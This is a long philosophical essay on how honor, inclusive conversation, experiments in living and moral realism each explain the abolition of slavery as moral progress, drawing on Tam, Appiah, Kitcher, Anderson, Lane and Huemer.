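Tam agrees that national honor moved the British public but thinks Appiah, who treats honor as a powerful motive, misses why it has authority. On Tam's view, honor gives people reasons to act that rest on what they owe one another. Tam takes this idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argues that a group creates a norm by joint commitment. The members let each other know, often just by conforming, that they are ready to follow a principle together. Each then owes it to the others to conform, whether or not the principle is good. Someone can justify wearing black to a funeral, for example, just by saying that people here do that.

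Tam calls reasoning from such commitments "we-reasoning." It differs from moral reasoning in who can take part and what counts as a reason. Anyone may object to a murder, but only members of a group have the standing to say what "we" have committed ourselves to, and they must appeal to something the group already values. To change a bad norm, a member has to show the others that following it betrays who they are, because showing that it is wrong isn't enough.

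Tam uses this to explain both why Britons accepted the slave trade and why they turned against it. In Tam's account, Britons before the 1770s took pride in their country's prosperity and secure private property, and the trade served both. They might privately think it cruel, but being a good Briton meant supporting it. The abolitionists then reinterpreted that national identity. Both sides said Britain stood for freedom, but the trade's defenders meant the freedom to buy and sell property, while the abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power, which no slave had. Granville Sharp called slavery a "national sin", and Hannah More's poem *Slavery* (1788) presented it as an insult to the empire her readers loved. Abolitionists also called the planters "colonials", as if they were not quite British.

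This explains why the Quakers had much more success against slavery after 1787, which Appiah's theory does not explain. Tam observes that they had condemned slavery for years with little effect on anyone else, because they appealed to their own religion, spoke mostly to each other and lived in ways that other Britons found strange. In 1787 they joined a national committee and began to address the public as fellow Britons, though their moral view of slavery had not changed.

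National honor can't by itself explain a change if it was present both before and after. Something must have made the new reading of British freedom more convincing than the old one. Tam points to Lord Mansfield's judgment in the Somerset case, which the public took to mean that English law did not recognise slavery. The ruling was narrower, but the misreading helps Tam's argument, since we-reasoning depends on what Britons believed about their own law. However, Mansfield ruled in 1772, fifteen years before the national campaign began.

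Tam concludes that most Britons' reason for joining the abolitionists was "fundamentally patriotic". Most of the evidence for this is what abolitionists wrote, which shows how they tried to persuade their readers but not what persuaded those readers. The wording of the petitions also gives some reason to doubt the claim, because many condemned the trade as contrary to humanity, justice and religion, none of which is peculiar to Britain. A historian could test it by counting how often petitions appealed to the nation's honor and checking whether those petitions attracted more signatures.

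Tam accepts that we-reasoning cannot start a moral change on its own. If every member of a group fails to see a wrong, or is afraid to mention it, nothing inside the group will prompt them to reconsider. In Tam's account, Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without the resistance of slaves, which taught white people that a slave was a person. Britons then had to put that lesson into terms that other Britons would accept.

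### When honor favors the wrong side

Appiah acknowledges that honor can motivate murder. In his lecture he cites a United Nations report from 2000 estimating that relatives kill perhaps 5,000 women and girls a year, many in the name of family honor. Women in Pakistan were already asking how a man who kills a woman of his own family can call himself honorable, and Appiah's plan to turn honor against these killings builds on that question.

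The American South is a harder case for his theory, and Davis notes that *The Honor Code* never mentions the region's distinctive culture of honor. In May 1856 Preston Brooks, a congressman from South Carolina, beat the antislavery senator Charles Sumner unconscious with a cane on the floor of the Senate, and admirers across the South sent Brooks new canes. Sumner had insulted one of Brooks's relatives in a speech about slavery. Brooks did not challenge him to a duel, because that would have acknowledged Sumner as an equal.

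Holbo quotes a 1775 remark by the British politician Edmund Burke that explains why slavery and honor went together in the American South. Burke said that where many people are slaves, freedom becomes "a kind of rank and privilege" for everyone else. Abolition would take that rank away, even from white men who owned no slaves. George Fitzhugh, a proslavery writer from Virginia, had argued before the Civil War that slavery need not depend on race. Holbo finds that after the South's defeat, Fitzhugh became obsessively hostile to black people and insisted that no material benefit should induce a white Southerner to live with them as equals. With slavery gone, he still held to his code of honor and now used it to defend white supremacy.

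Appiah's theory can explain why outside criticism worked on Kang but not on Brooks. Kang accepted the standard by which foreigners judged China. Most white Southerners did not accept Boston's standards, so they resented Boston's contempt as one more insult. But if so, honor helps reformers only where people already share enough of the reformers' moral standard to feel ashamed, and it makes people more stubborn where they reject that standard.

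Klenk and colleagues warn that the examples in this field probably suffer from selection bias, because philosophers tend to study changes they approve of. Appiah's three historical cases all ended well. A fair test of his theory would also have to include societies where honor was strong and the injustice continued.

### Do workers' signatures count as change from below?

If British workers helped to end slavery out of self-respect, their part in it can be counted, at least partly, as resistance from below. They had little power in their own country, and petitioning was one of the few political acts open to them. *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020), a study of petitions to the House of Commons, points out that every British subject had the formal right to petition, including the women and poor men who could not vote. Older historians of popular protest, such as E. P. Thompson,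 had little interest in petitions because they were such polite appeals to the authorities. According to the study, however, petitions could lead to substantial changes, and ordinary people organised some of them as well as signing them. Still, signing a petition that a manufacturer had started took much less initiative than starting one.

These workers were "below" members of Parliament, but slavery did not oppress them, and they wore cotton and ate sugar that slaves had produced. Appiah says they were defending their own honor, not the dignity of the slave. Their signatures are therefore no evidence for Anderson's claim that the oppressed corrected the moral errors of the people who held power over them.

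A worker who mainly resented slavery as an insult to labor might also have seen slaves as rivals for public sympathy. In 1830 Richard Oastler, who campaigned for shorter factory hours, wrote to a Leeds newspaper that children in Yorkshire's worsted mills were enduring slavery worse than that in the colonies. He accused local abolitionists of ignoring it. His comparison could lead readers to oppose both evils or to think they should help the mill children first.

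In the full sense, honor from below would be the honor of the enslaved themselves. In 1834, when he was about sixteen, Frederick Douglass fought back against Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking the will of difficult slaves. They struggled for nearly two hours, and Covey never whipped him again. Douglass later wrote that the fight revived his "crushed self-respect" and made him determined to be free. He remained a slave for four more years but no longer accepted the code under which a slave had no honor to defend.

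## Could an inclusive conversation replace the struggle?

Before Douglass fought Covey, he complained to his owner, Thomas Auld. Covey had beaten him until he bled, and Douglass walked seven miles to ask Auld for protection. Auld sent him back. Kitcher hopes that societies can learn to hear complaints like this one, so that moral progress depends less on who wins a fight. He developed the underlying theory in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and a method for hearing such complaints in *Moral Progress* (2021).

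### Morality as a human invention

Kitcher calls his theory pragmatic naturalism. It is naturalist because it explains morality without a god or a separate realm of values, and pragmatic because it judges a moral change by the problems it solves. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) begins with the limited altruism of our ancestors. An altruist, in Kitcher's sense, is an animal that adjusts its wishes, feelings and intentions to those it perceives in another animal, without expecting anything in return. Chimpanzees and bonobos do this well enough to live in groups, but not reliably. They ignore a companion's wishes when a reward is tempting or when the companion belongs to a rival alliance, then spend a long time grooming one another to restore peace.

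Early humans probably lived in much the same way. Kitcher argues that at some point they began to agree on rules against the most troublesome behavior, such as violence and refusing to share. People at first obeyed out of fear, and later also out of pride, solidarity or awe of spirits. A band that wanted to trade with a neighboring band had to extend some of its rules to strangers. On this account, morality is a social technology that makes up for weak sympathy, or a "responsiveness amplifier", as the book puts it (quoted in Testini's 2024 review, *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*).

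Evidence from so long ago is thin, and Kitcher claims only that morality *could* have developed like this. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that morality's history starts well before the failures of altruism that Kitcher dates to about 50,000 years ago. An error about the date would do little harm to his proposals for present disputes. His claim that there are no moral truths to discover matters more, because it leaves him without an independent standard for telling when a society has improved.

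Kitcher supports this claim with the case of the Quaker reformer John Woolman. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so but felt uneasy. Over the following months, he talked to fellow Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery until he was determined to oppose it. Kitcher contrasts him with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. The glow explains Röntgen's new belief, but thousands of Woolman's contemporaries had seen the same things Woolman had. Kitcher concludes that Woolman reopened a conversation about how people should live together, rather than discovering anything.

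The comparison proves less than Kitcher wants, because mathematicians also make discoveries without observing anything new, and moral discovery might be like theirs. Benedict Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, finds it far more plausible that Woolman simply came to see selling human beings as wrong. Kitcher also notes that no individual slave appears as a full character in Woolman's journal. On his own account, then, the conversation that started the movement took place among free people, so it is poor evidence for the value of including everyone.

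Kitcher defines moral progress as overcoming a present problem, so he does not need a moral truth to aim at. Under an early version of the law of retaliation, if a man killed another man's child, the killer's own child was put to death. Punishing the killer instead was an improvement, and people could recognise it as one without knowing what perfect justice would be. In this theory truth comes after progress, because a moral judgment counts as true if it stays stable as people go on using the right method.

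But solving a problem can't be enough for moral progress. After the rebellion of 1831, the Jamaican authorities executed hundreds of rebels and restored order, which solved a problem for them. Wilkinson (2025), in *On Progress*, makes this point with the example of a dictatorship that ends protests by sending the protesters to camps. Kitcher rules out such solutions by asking whether everyone concerned would endorse them, and his principles of democratic contractualism explain how to ask this.

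### The eleven principles

Frederic Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists the principles in full. In plainer words, and grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Number | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a problem | 1 | A situation is a problem on its face if some person or group resents that accepted morality permits it. |
| | 6 | People are justified in treating it as a problem if a proper inquiry would conclude that it is one. |
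| | 10 | Even when nobody complains, societies should periodically review whether they can justify treating some ways of living as unsuitable for some groups. |
| | 11 | If someone cites such a restriction as a reason not to sympathise with the challengers, a second inquiry should examine the restriction. |
| Ranking urgency | 2 | A problem on its face should start a moral inquiry if it is urgent. |
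| | 4 | A challenge is urgent if well-informed representatives of every perspective in the group, disposed to sympathise with the challengers, would rank it among the urgent ones. |
| | 5 | A group chooses its inquiries justifiably if it takes up only urgent challenges and does not pass over one that these representatives would unanimously rank above a challenge it took up. |
| Holding the conversation | 3 | A proper inquiry is an ideal conversation suited to the situation. |
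| | 7 | In an ideal conversation, every stakeholder's perspective has a representative, proposals and the reasons for them fit the best available information, and the participants engage with one another sympathetically. |
| Defining progress | 8 | A proposal is a justified resolution if an ideal conversation, representing the stakeholders in both the old situation and the new one, would endorse the change. |
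| | 9 | A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of justified resolutions. |

One person's resentment is enough for a complaint. A slaveholder who resented losing his slaves would therefore have one too, and Kitcher relies on the later principles to distinguish the slaveholder's complaint from the slaves'.

Principle 5, the rule about choosing inquiries, is also weak. Under it, a society that took up the slave trade before slavery, as the London committee did, would be at fault only if *every* representative in the ideal deliberation, including the sugar merchants' representative, ranked slavery as more urgent.

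Under Principle 9, Kitcher can't count a practice as progress just because it lasts. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but not through a series of decisions that slaves had helped to make. But nobody can ever finish the test, because the series of decisions has no end. People can say that abolition has survived every challenge so far and that they expect it to survive the next one.

### A complaint from Jamaica in 1788

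Suppose that in 1788 a woman who cuts cane on a Jamaican sugar estate objects that her owner can have her flogged and can sell her children. She wants to be free. Her resentment is enough to satisfy principle 1, but her complaint would have gone no further than the estate. She had no vote, Jamaican courts did not accept a slave's testimony against a white person, and the overseer could flog her if she complained to him.

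Someone else might have carried her complaint to London. Equiano was living there, and in March he petitioned Queen Charlotte on behalf of enslaved people. Principle 4 would then have required representatives of every perspective to consider how urgent the complaint was. Parliament had no such representatives, and it was considering only the slave trade, not slavery in the colonies. That summer it limited the number of captives a slave ship could carry and postponed the question of the trade to the next session.

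The nearest thing to Kitcher's conversation was an inquiry into the slave trade that a committee of the Privy Council, the king's formal advisers, had opened in February. The committee questioned merchants, naval officers and ships' surgeons. For Jamaica it relied heavily on Stephen Fuller, the colony's paid agent in London, and on planters. Principle 7 would have given the woman a representative and thrown out any proposal that rested on a false claim, such as that slaves were content. If the planters had answered that Africans were unfit for freedom, principle 11 would have required a separate inquiry into whether that was true, whereas the committee was free to accept the claim without one.

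A conversation that included everyone might not have freed enslaved people quickly. Wilkinson imagines enslaved people and enslavers in the nineteenth-century United States following Kitcher's method. They might agree on gradual emancipation, on payment to the owners, on confining slavery to the states that already had it, or on sending freed people to Africa. The method doesn't rank these outcomes. Wilkinson also argues that it could never produce immediate abolition, because the enslaved would have to accommodate the enslavers' interests.

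That last step assumes that slaveholders would still want to own people after coming to sympathise fully with them. Kitcher expects participants' wishes to change as they engage with one another, and a planter whose wishes had changed enough might agree to free everyone at once. But he would no longer represent the planters of 1788. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, identifies a tension between including everyone and requiring the participants to be virtuous. A planter who joins unchanged can hold out for a compromise, but requiring him to change first means that the hardest part is over before the conversation begins. Testini adds that the method already seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to take part.

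Kitcher does not think people have to assemble a group for every moral problem. According to Lane, he recommends that individuals try to imagine the conversation the group would have. This is sensible advice for a quarrel between neighbors, but for slavery it has the same weakness as imagined cases. Condorcet thought at length about the slaves' interests and still came up with his timetable.

### Conversation or power?

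*Moral Progress* includes comments by three philosophers, Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. One of them objects that much moral progress has not fundamentally been "a history of conversation at all, but a history of power", in which dominant groups used their power against the oppressed, who eventually seized some of it. Kellogg quotes this passage without naming its author, who is most likely Srinivasan, since her comment is titled "The Limits of Conversation".

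The Jamaican woman's case supports the objection. A better argument would not have given her a vote or a hearing in court, and the people who could have granted them had reasons not to. Kitcher's description of the past also overstates the importance of conversation. Lane quotes his advice to compress the history of moral change and "focus only on the heroes", after which Kitcher expects something like the ideal conversation to emerge. It may, but reading the history of British emancipation this way leaves out most of the people who burned the estates.

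Kitcher replies that progress was needlessly slow and bloody because the oppressed were denied a fair hearing, an error that a better method could correct. The British act of 1833 gives this reply some support. Its apprenticeship system, which no enslaved person had helped to design, collapsed after four years. If ministers had asked enslaved people about the plan, Parliament could have learned that it would fail before imposing it on hundreds of thousands of them.

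So an inclusive conversation could have improved what the struggle won. It is much harder to see how one could have begun without the struggle, because the owners would have had to agree to it when they had nothing to fear from refusing. Kitcher offers a modern model in his interview with Justice Everywhere, calling President Emmanuel Macron's Citizens' Convention on Climate a good start. The convention brought together 150 French people, chosen by lot, in 2019 and 2020. Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some and his government weakened others, and the members had no way to hold him to his promise.

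Kitcher continued this project in *The Rich and the Poor* (2025), where he argues that ethical inquiry needs a place in political life and policymaking. If the law obliged governments to respond to such an inquiry, they would find it harder to ignore. But people without power would first have to persuade or force a legislature to pass that law.

Testini raises the related doubt that Kitcher's method is too rationalist. Many people know what is right and still don't do it, and a conversation that corrects their beliefs may not change their motives. Appiah tries to use honor to explain what moves such people to act. Kitcher can answer that his participants have to feel for one another as well as exchange reasons, but he then needs a way to produce that feeling in people who would lose by it.

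Kellogg thinks neither side of this dispute explains how people give up preferences that seemed fixed. Preferences rest on habits, which seldom change through talk alone. Kellogg argues that they can change during a long conflict, because the conflict alters what people are arguing about. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who built a device that let patients end their own lives and went to prison for homicide in 1999. The public had argued over whether such deaths were suicide or murder. After he was imprisoned, according to Kellogg, the public turned to the medical, legal and family questions, and many places began to permit assisted death under set conditions. Kellogg overstates the effect of the prison sentence, since Oregon's voters had approved such a law in 1994, but Kevorkian's campaign was already under way by then.

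The British debate over slavery shifted in a similar way. In 1788 Parliament argued about how many captives a ship could carry, and in 1792 about how soon to end the slave trade. By 1833 men who would once have defended slavery were bargaining over the terms of its end, including how much to pay the owners and how long freed people should work for them.

But conflict does not always move a debate in this direction. Nat Turner's revolt unsettled the habits of Virginia's legislators but could not determine what replaced those habits, and the legislators passed harsher laws. Kellogg's account therefore needs something like Kitcher's standard, so that people can say why one way of settling a conflict is better than another.

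### When nobody complains

A method that begins with complaints has difficulty when the oppressed don't complain. Kitcher distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which others ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed share their society's judgments and don't protest. More exactly, false consciousness arises when a community holds that some ways of living are not for a particular group, some members of the group could live well in those ways, and at least some of them accept the restriction. In the extreme case, everyone accepts it. Kitcher's main example is the position of women. He added the periodic reviews of principle 10 to deal with such cases, and his chief tool for them is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed in Victorian Britain.

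Lane argues that Kitcher isn't entitled to principle 10. The argument uses a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is an *imperfect* procedure, because the defendant either did it or did not, and even a well-run trial may get this wrong. A fair lottery is a *pure* procedure, because no independent fact settles who ought to win, and any result is fair if the draw was. Lane reads democratic contractualism as a pure procedure for moral progress, and then reasons as follows:

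1. If the procedure is pure, a change counts as progress only because the ideal conversation would endorse it.
2. The conversation starts from complaints.
3. In the extreme case of false consciousness there are no complaints.
4. So nothing in the procedure can show that anything is wrong, or that anyone ought to look.

Kitcher might say that the women's beliefs are suspect because they learned them from men who claimed moral authority. Lane answers that a belief with a bad origin may still survive a better conversation. Kitcher might also say that such beliefs will lead a society astray, but a society can't go astray if no right answer exists apart from the procedure. Lane concludes that Kitcher must either deny any duty to make progress when nobody complains or accept a moral standard from outside the conversation. Lane would deny the duty, arguing that "being told is almost always" how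 individuals learn of a wrong.

Jaeggi proposes looking for crises and breakdowns in a society's way of life instead of waiting for complaints. Wilkinson objects that some grave wrongs cause no visible crisis, such as suttee, in which Hindu widows burned to death on their husbands' funeral pyres. Many people regarded it as a sacred act of loyalty. The British authorities banned it in 1829, after missionaries and Indian campaigners had condemned it. Some people did complain, then, but the campaigners objected to the practice itself and not to a breakdown it had caused, so their complaints don't answer Wilkinson's objection. The British slave trade is a similar problem for Jaeggi, because it was flourishing when the London committee set out to end it.

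The escapes and rebellions show that slavery in the British colonies was never a case of extreme false consciousness. When enslaved people seemed to accept slavery, it was often out of fear. Kitcher can therefore justify periodic reviews without relying on an outside standard. A method that starts from complaints works only if people can make them, so those who use it should periodically check whether a silent group is content or afraid.

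That reason no longer applies if the members of a group truly want nothing else. Kitcher could reply that they would complain if they had tried another life, and his principles already appeal to what people *would* say if they had the best information. But he would then have to explain why the wishes people have after trying another life count for more than those they had before. His Principle 10 suggests an answer, because it measures urgency by the suffering and confinement a restriction would cause if it turned out to be unwarranted. On that wording, they matter whether or not the victim objects to them. So Kitcher already uses a standard from outside the conversation, and Lane is right that he can't also hold that the conversation alone makes a change progressive.

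Lane also objects that Kitcher cannot explain why moral progress matters in itself. If people invented morality because living with one another's failures of sympathy was unpleasant, they have a practical reason to keep improving it. But abolition seems to matter because of what owners were doing to slaves. Lane suggests that moral facts might resemble facts about money or marriage, which exist because people take part in a shared practice. This would give moral claims more authority than private preferences have. It would also make the wrongness of slavery depend on which practice people shared, and for most of history the shared practice allowed slavery.

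Kitcher would do better to keep the outside standard and treat his conversation as an imperfect procedure, like a trial. He could no longer claim that the conversation defines progress, but it could still help people find out where they had gone wrong. Lane's preferred solution has a worse drawback. In his first autobiography, Douglass wrote that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". If people have no duty to change anything until someone complains, then neighbors would have a duty to intervene against an owner who let his slaves learn to read, but not against one who destroyed their every wish for freedom.

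## How can we know that abolition was progress?

Most people today would judge abolition by their own moral beliefs. They think slavery is wrong, so a society that ends it has improved. But slaveholders could reason in the same way from their own beliefs and conclude that a society founded on slavery was an improvement. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, told a crowd in Savannah that Thomas Jefferson's generation had been mistaken in thinking slavery wrong in principle. He said the Confederacy was the first government in history to rest on the truth, as he saw it, that black people were not the equals of white people. Stephens thought he was describing moral progress. He compared this supposed truth with the discoveries of Galileo and called it "slow in the process of its development, like all other truths".

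Judging the past by present beliefs is circular. If the Confederacy had won the war, schools in Georgia might now teach Stephens's speech as a step forward. To avoid this, we need what the British philosopher Bernard Williams called a "theory of error", an explanation of why earlier people went wrong that does more than point out that they disagreed with us.

Pragmatists such as Anderson look for that explanation in how people arrived at their beliefs. *Vindicating universalism* (Charlie Blunden and Benedict Lane, 2024) compares this to trusting a drug because of how researchers tested it. Stephens's view does badly by this standard because it developed in states that censored the mail, punished people for teaching slaves to read and barred slaves from testifying against whites. One can fault this way of forming beliefs without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

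One of Anderson's two methods is to correct the bias of the powerful. The other resembles a study that follows patients for years to see how a treatment affects them.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill defended "experiments of living" in *On Liberty* (1859), thinking mostly of individuals. Anderson applies the idea to whole societies. Members of a society disagree about what would happen under different rules. The society changes a rule, and everyone affected finds out what living under the new one is like. They then keep, revise or drop it. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson describes this as trying out moral expectations in practice to "see whether we can live with those principles". The consequences have to satisfy everyone who lives under the rule, including people who had no part in making it.

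Anderson thinks that experiments in living correct bias best when everyone affected can help construct them and interpret the results. Freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States did a good deal of both, although few people had invited them to take part.

Politicians of the time also called emancipation an experiment. Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the British act of 1833, spoke of a "mighty experiment". According to *Emancipation to Indenture*, its failure could have done lasting damage to Britain's whole effort against slavery and the slave trade in the Atlantic. Most white observers thought the experiment tested whether black people would work without the whip, and by work they meant growing sugar, coffee or cotton for export.

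### Haiti

The French commissioners who ended slavery in Saint-Domingue in 1793 wanted the plantations to keep running, so they ordered former slaves to stay and work for a share of the crop. Workers immediately resisted these terms by taking Saturdays off, and women demanded the same share as men. Toussaint Louverture, who needed exports to pay for his army, later put field workers under military discipline. In 1801 he banned the sale of plots smaller than about 160 acres to stop workers from leaving to farm for themselves. That October, plantation workers in the north rebelled, and Toussaint had his adopted nephew, General Moïse, shot for siding with them.

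After independence, Haitian farmers continued the dispute with their own governments. In the south, President Alexandre Pétion began dividing up the estates in 1809, and the north followed about ten years later. President Jean-Pierre Boyer agreed to pay France an enormous indemnity, and in 1826 he issued a code that bound workers to the land, but most of them ignored it. By 1840 Haiti was a country of small farmers.

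Foreigners judged abolition in Haiti by its exports. Saint-Domingue, as Haiti was then called, had shipped about 140 million pounds of sugar in 1789, and by the mid-1820s Haiti shipped almost none. Defenders of slavery in London took this as proof that free black people would not work. But Haiti still exported around half as much coffee as before the revolution. Haitians had given up the crop most closely tied to how they had worked as slaves, since sugar needs a mill and gangs of workers, while a family can grow coffee on a hillside plot.

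### Jamaica

Under the British act, Jamaican apprentices owed their former owners about forty hours of unpaid work a week. VAHS's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) describes this as a regulated kind of forced labor. Griffith Hughes (2003) identifies four parties with a stake in the outcome: the British government, the Jamaican Assembly, the planters and the apprentices. The first three made or enforced the rules.

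The apprentices could still report what the rules were like. James Williams, a young apprentice whom abolitionists brought to London in 1837, published a narrative in which he said that apprentices got "a great deal more punishment now than they did when they was slaves". He described floggings and the treadmill, a turning wheel of steps that prisoners had to keep climbing. An official inquiry in Jamaica confirmed much of his account, and apprenticeship ended in 1838.

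The dispute then moved to wages, rent and land. Planters charged freed people rent for the cottages and gardens they had used while enslaved, sometimes charging each member of the household separately, and evicted families who refused the wages on offer. Thousands of families moved to plots in the hills, often in villages that Baptist ministers had helped found. Many women gave up field work. In the 1840s Jamaica produced about half as much sugar as it had in the decade before emancipation.

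This embarrassed the abolitionists, because their opponents had predicted it. History in Focus reports that most of them had not expected so many people to leave the plantations, and blamed the planters and the authorities instead of their own unrealistic hopes. They had said that freed people would become "peasants", but *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (Scanlan, 2020) shows that they meant plantation laborers on low wages, not farmers with their own land. Many abolitionists and planters therefore judged emancipation by much the same result.

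### The United States

Northerners began their own trial of free labor during the Civil War. In November 1861 the Union navy captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina, where fleeing owners had left about ten thousand slaves behind. Edward Philbrick, a Boston businessman, bought plantations there to show that free workers could grow cotton more cheaply than slaves. The workers preferred to plant corn and potatoes, which they could eat, and they complained about the wages he paid.

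In January 1865 General William Sherman and the secretary of war asked twenty black church leaders in Savannah what they understood by slavery and freedom. Garrison Frazier, a minister who had bought his own freedom, answered for the group. He said slavery was taking by force "the work of another man, and not by his consent". Freedom meant keeping the fruit of their own labor, and for that they needed land. Sherman set aside a strip of the coast for black families, in plots of up to forty acres, but within a year President Andrew Johnson was returning it to the former owners.

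After emancipation, Mississippi and South Carolina passed laws to force freed people into yearly labor contracts. Freed people refused to go back to working in gangs under an overseer, and many women left the fields for at least part of the year. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimate that hours worked per black Southerner fell by about a third. Planters called this idleness. Sharecropping became the usual arrangement, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the landowner around half the crop. It kept many families in debt but freed them from daily supervision. By the late 1870s the South was growing more cotton than before the war, although white farmers now grew a larger share of it.

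Anderson argues that in all three places freed people's demands shaped how their societies understood freedom and partly corrected white beliefs about them. Many white observers, however, read the same events as confirming what they already thought.

### What the fall in output meant

In 1849 the essayist Thomas Carlyle described Jamaicans sitting among their pumpkins while the sugar cane rotted uncut, and he wanted someone to force them to work. Mill replied the following month. "There is nothing laudable in work for work's sake," he wrote, and asked what the work was for. Carlyle took the empty cane fields as proof that black people were unfit for freedom, but the freed people who had left to work for themselves saw this as a result of their freedom.

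A comparison of Barbados and Jamaica favors Mill's reading over Carlyle's. If Carlyle was right that freed people would not work without force, sugar output should have fallen everywhere, and their own farms should have failed too. If Mill was right that they wanted independence, output should have fallen most where they could get land. In Barbados, where sugar estates covered nearly all the land, output held up and later rose. In Jamaica, which had plenty of unused upland, output halved, while freed people established about twenty thousand small farms by the mid-1840s.

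Love of independence was not the only reason workers left the estates. Griffith Hughes argues that the planters drove them away by answering emancipation with coercion when they needed cooperation. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions Removing the Sugar Coating* (2024) finds a similar mechanism in fourteen British sugar colonies between 1838 and 1913. While sugar was profitable, planters used the legislatures, courts and police to stop people earning a living off the plantation, which held down wages. As sugar became less profitable, they spent less on coercion and wages rose, so the decline that Carlyle lamented was often good for the workers.

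But independence did not make most freed people prosperous. Many had hoped that they would become comfortable farmers or earn more as plantation workers, but Emmer points out in *A "Spirit of Independence" or Lack of Education for the Market* that on average they did neither. Abolition looks better when measured by survival, a standard slaveholders could hardly reject, since they boasted of how well they looked after their slaves. Jamaica's enslaved population fell from about 346,000 in 1817 to 311,000 in 1834. Its total population grew from about 377,000 in 1844 to 441,000 in 1861, despite a terrible cholera epidemic.

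Someone still has to decide how much exports, incomes and survival matter. Anderson would look to the people who had lived under both systems. Freed people complained bitterly about apprenticeship, sharecropping and Toussaint's regulations, but no large number of them in any of the three countries asked to be slaves again. In the 1930s some elderly black Southerners told government interviewers that life had been better under slavery, but most of the interviewers were white and the country was in the Depression. The experiment could have turned out as proslavery writers predicted, which makes its result better evidence than an argument that could reach only one conclusion.

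### Whose experience counts?

A Jamaican planter could have accepted all these findings and still called emancipation a failure, because he had lost much of his income and saw no reason why a field worker's satisfaction should matter as much as his own. Anderson needs to explain why it should, and Blunden and Lane argue that her answer brings the circularity back.

They quote her remark that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity". This presupposes moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing because they are human. It allows for special duties, so parents can still put their own children first. Universalism is itself a moral belief, and a fairly recent one. The historian Siep Stuurman, whom they cite, says that for most of history "the inferiority of the stranger was self-evident". Not everyone holds the belief today either.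 A survey of about 64,000 people in sixty countries found large differences in how much weight people give strangers compared with members of their own group.

If universalism is part of the method, using the method to show that the spread of universalism was progress is circular. Blunden and Lane make the same objection to Kitcher, whose ideal conversation gives every affected person a voice. A slaveholder could say that both philosophers' methods assume what they are meant to show.

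Against many actual slaveholders, though, Anderson needs a weaker premise, because in claiming that their slaves were contented they had already conceded that the slaves' experience counts for something. The argument also doesn't require full equality. In 1860 there were about two enslaved people in the South for every member of a slaveholding family. If each slave gained at least as much from freedom as each member of those families lost, emancipation did more good than harm even if a slave counts for only a little over half as much as an owner. Adding up gains and losses is cruder than Anderson's own test, but it shows that slavery fails by standards well short of universalism. The objection still holds for someone who gives slaves no weight at all, or who thinks that God has settled the matter.

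### What universalism is for

Blunden and Lane try to rescue Anderson's method with a pragmatic genealogy, an account of an idea's origins that shows what human needs it serves. They argue that universalist norms help large numbers of strangers cooperate.

Clans can hold many people together through loyalty to relatives and suspicion of everyone else, so a large group does not necessarily need universalism. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Blunden and Lane argue that Western Europe took a different course after the Catholic Church began restricting marriage between cousins and in-laws in the fifth century. Over several centuries these restrictions weakened the clans. People increasingly lived and traded with strangers, and they looked for partners who would treat them fairly without a family tie. People who were fair only when it benefited themselves would get a reputation for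 hypocrisy. Norms of fairness therefore work best when people value them for their own sake.

Some of the evidence that weaker clans help strangers to cooperate comes from economics. Among 74 countries, those with stronger kinship ties tend to be poorer, with a correlation of −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Economists still found the pattern after adjusting for geography, culture and other factors. This is moderate support, but prosperity is only an indirect sign of universalist norms.

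Atlantic slavery is an awkward case for the theory. Liverpool's merchants and insurers trusted strangers on three continents, and they used that trust to buy and sell people. They needed their partners to deal fairly but did not have to regard enslaved people as equals. Blunden and Lane can reply that once Enlightenment thinkers had made equality the starting point, anyone who wanted to exploit others had to offer a reason. Stuurman sorts these reasons into four kinds: the economic benefits of inequality, natural differences between the sexes, racial classification, and theories that ranked peoples by their stage of development. Critics could then refute these reasons, as freed people and their allies often did. On this account, universalism made it possible to demand a justification for slavery, but people still had to demand one.

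Blunden and Lane say they are vindicating universalism, not proving it morally correct. They compare universalism to a hinge that has to stay in place for the door to turn. Their argument is for people who depend on cooperation with strangers and already believe in equal standing, but have begun to doubt it. Stephens, who was not one of them, would have agreed that trust between strangers was useful, since cotton exports depended on it, but nothing in the genealogy would have shown him that he owed equal standing to the slaves who worked his land.

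### The realist's answer

Michael Huemer would tell Stephens that he was simply wrong. Huemer is a moral realist, someone who believes that there are moral facts whatever anybody thinks of them. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* he writes: "Why was slavery abolished? Because slavery was unjust." His argument runs as follows:

1. Over the centuries, attitudes have changed in the same direction on slavery, torture, war, women's rights, democracy and empire.
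2. All these changes fit one outlook, which Huemer calls liberalism. It recognises people as moral equals, respects their dignity and opposes gratuitous violence.
3. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain the change.
4. Separate local causes would make it an extraordinary coincidence. Lincoln's need to win a war may explain emancipation in the United States, but not why every other country outlawed slavery too.
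5. The best explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this, much as astronomers in different countries have come to agree about the age of the Earth.

Huemer's argument is less circular than it sounds, because he can describe the trend without approving of it. But he infers truth from agreement, and slaveholders did the same. Stephens, for example, predicted that the educated world would eventually accept his doctrine as it had accepted Galileo's.

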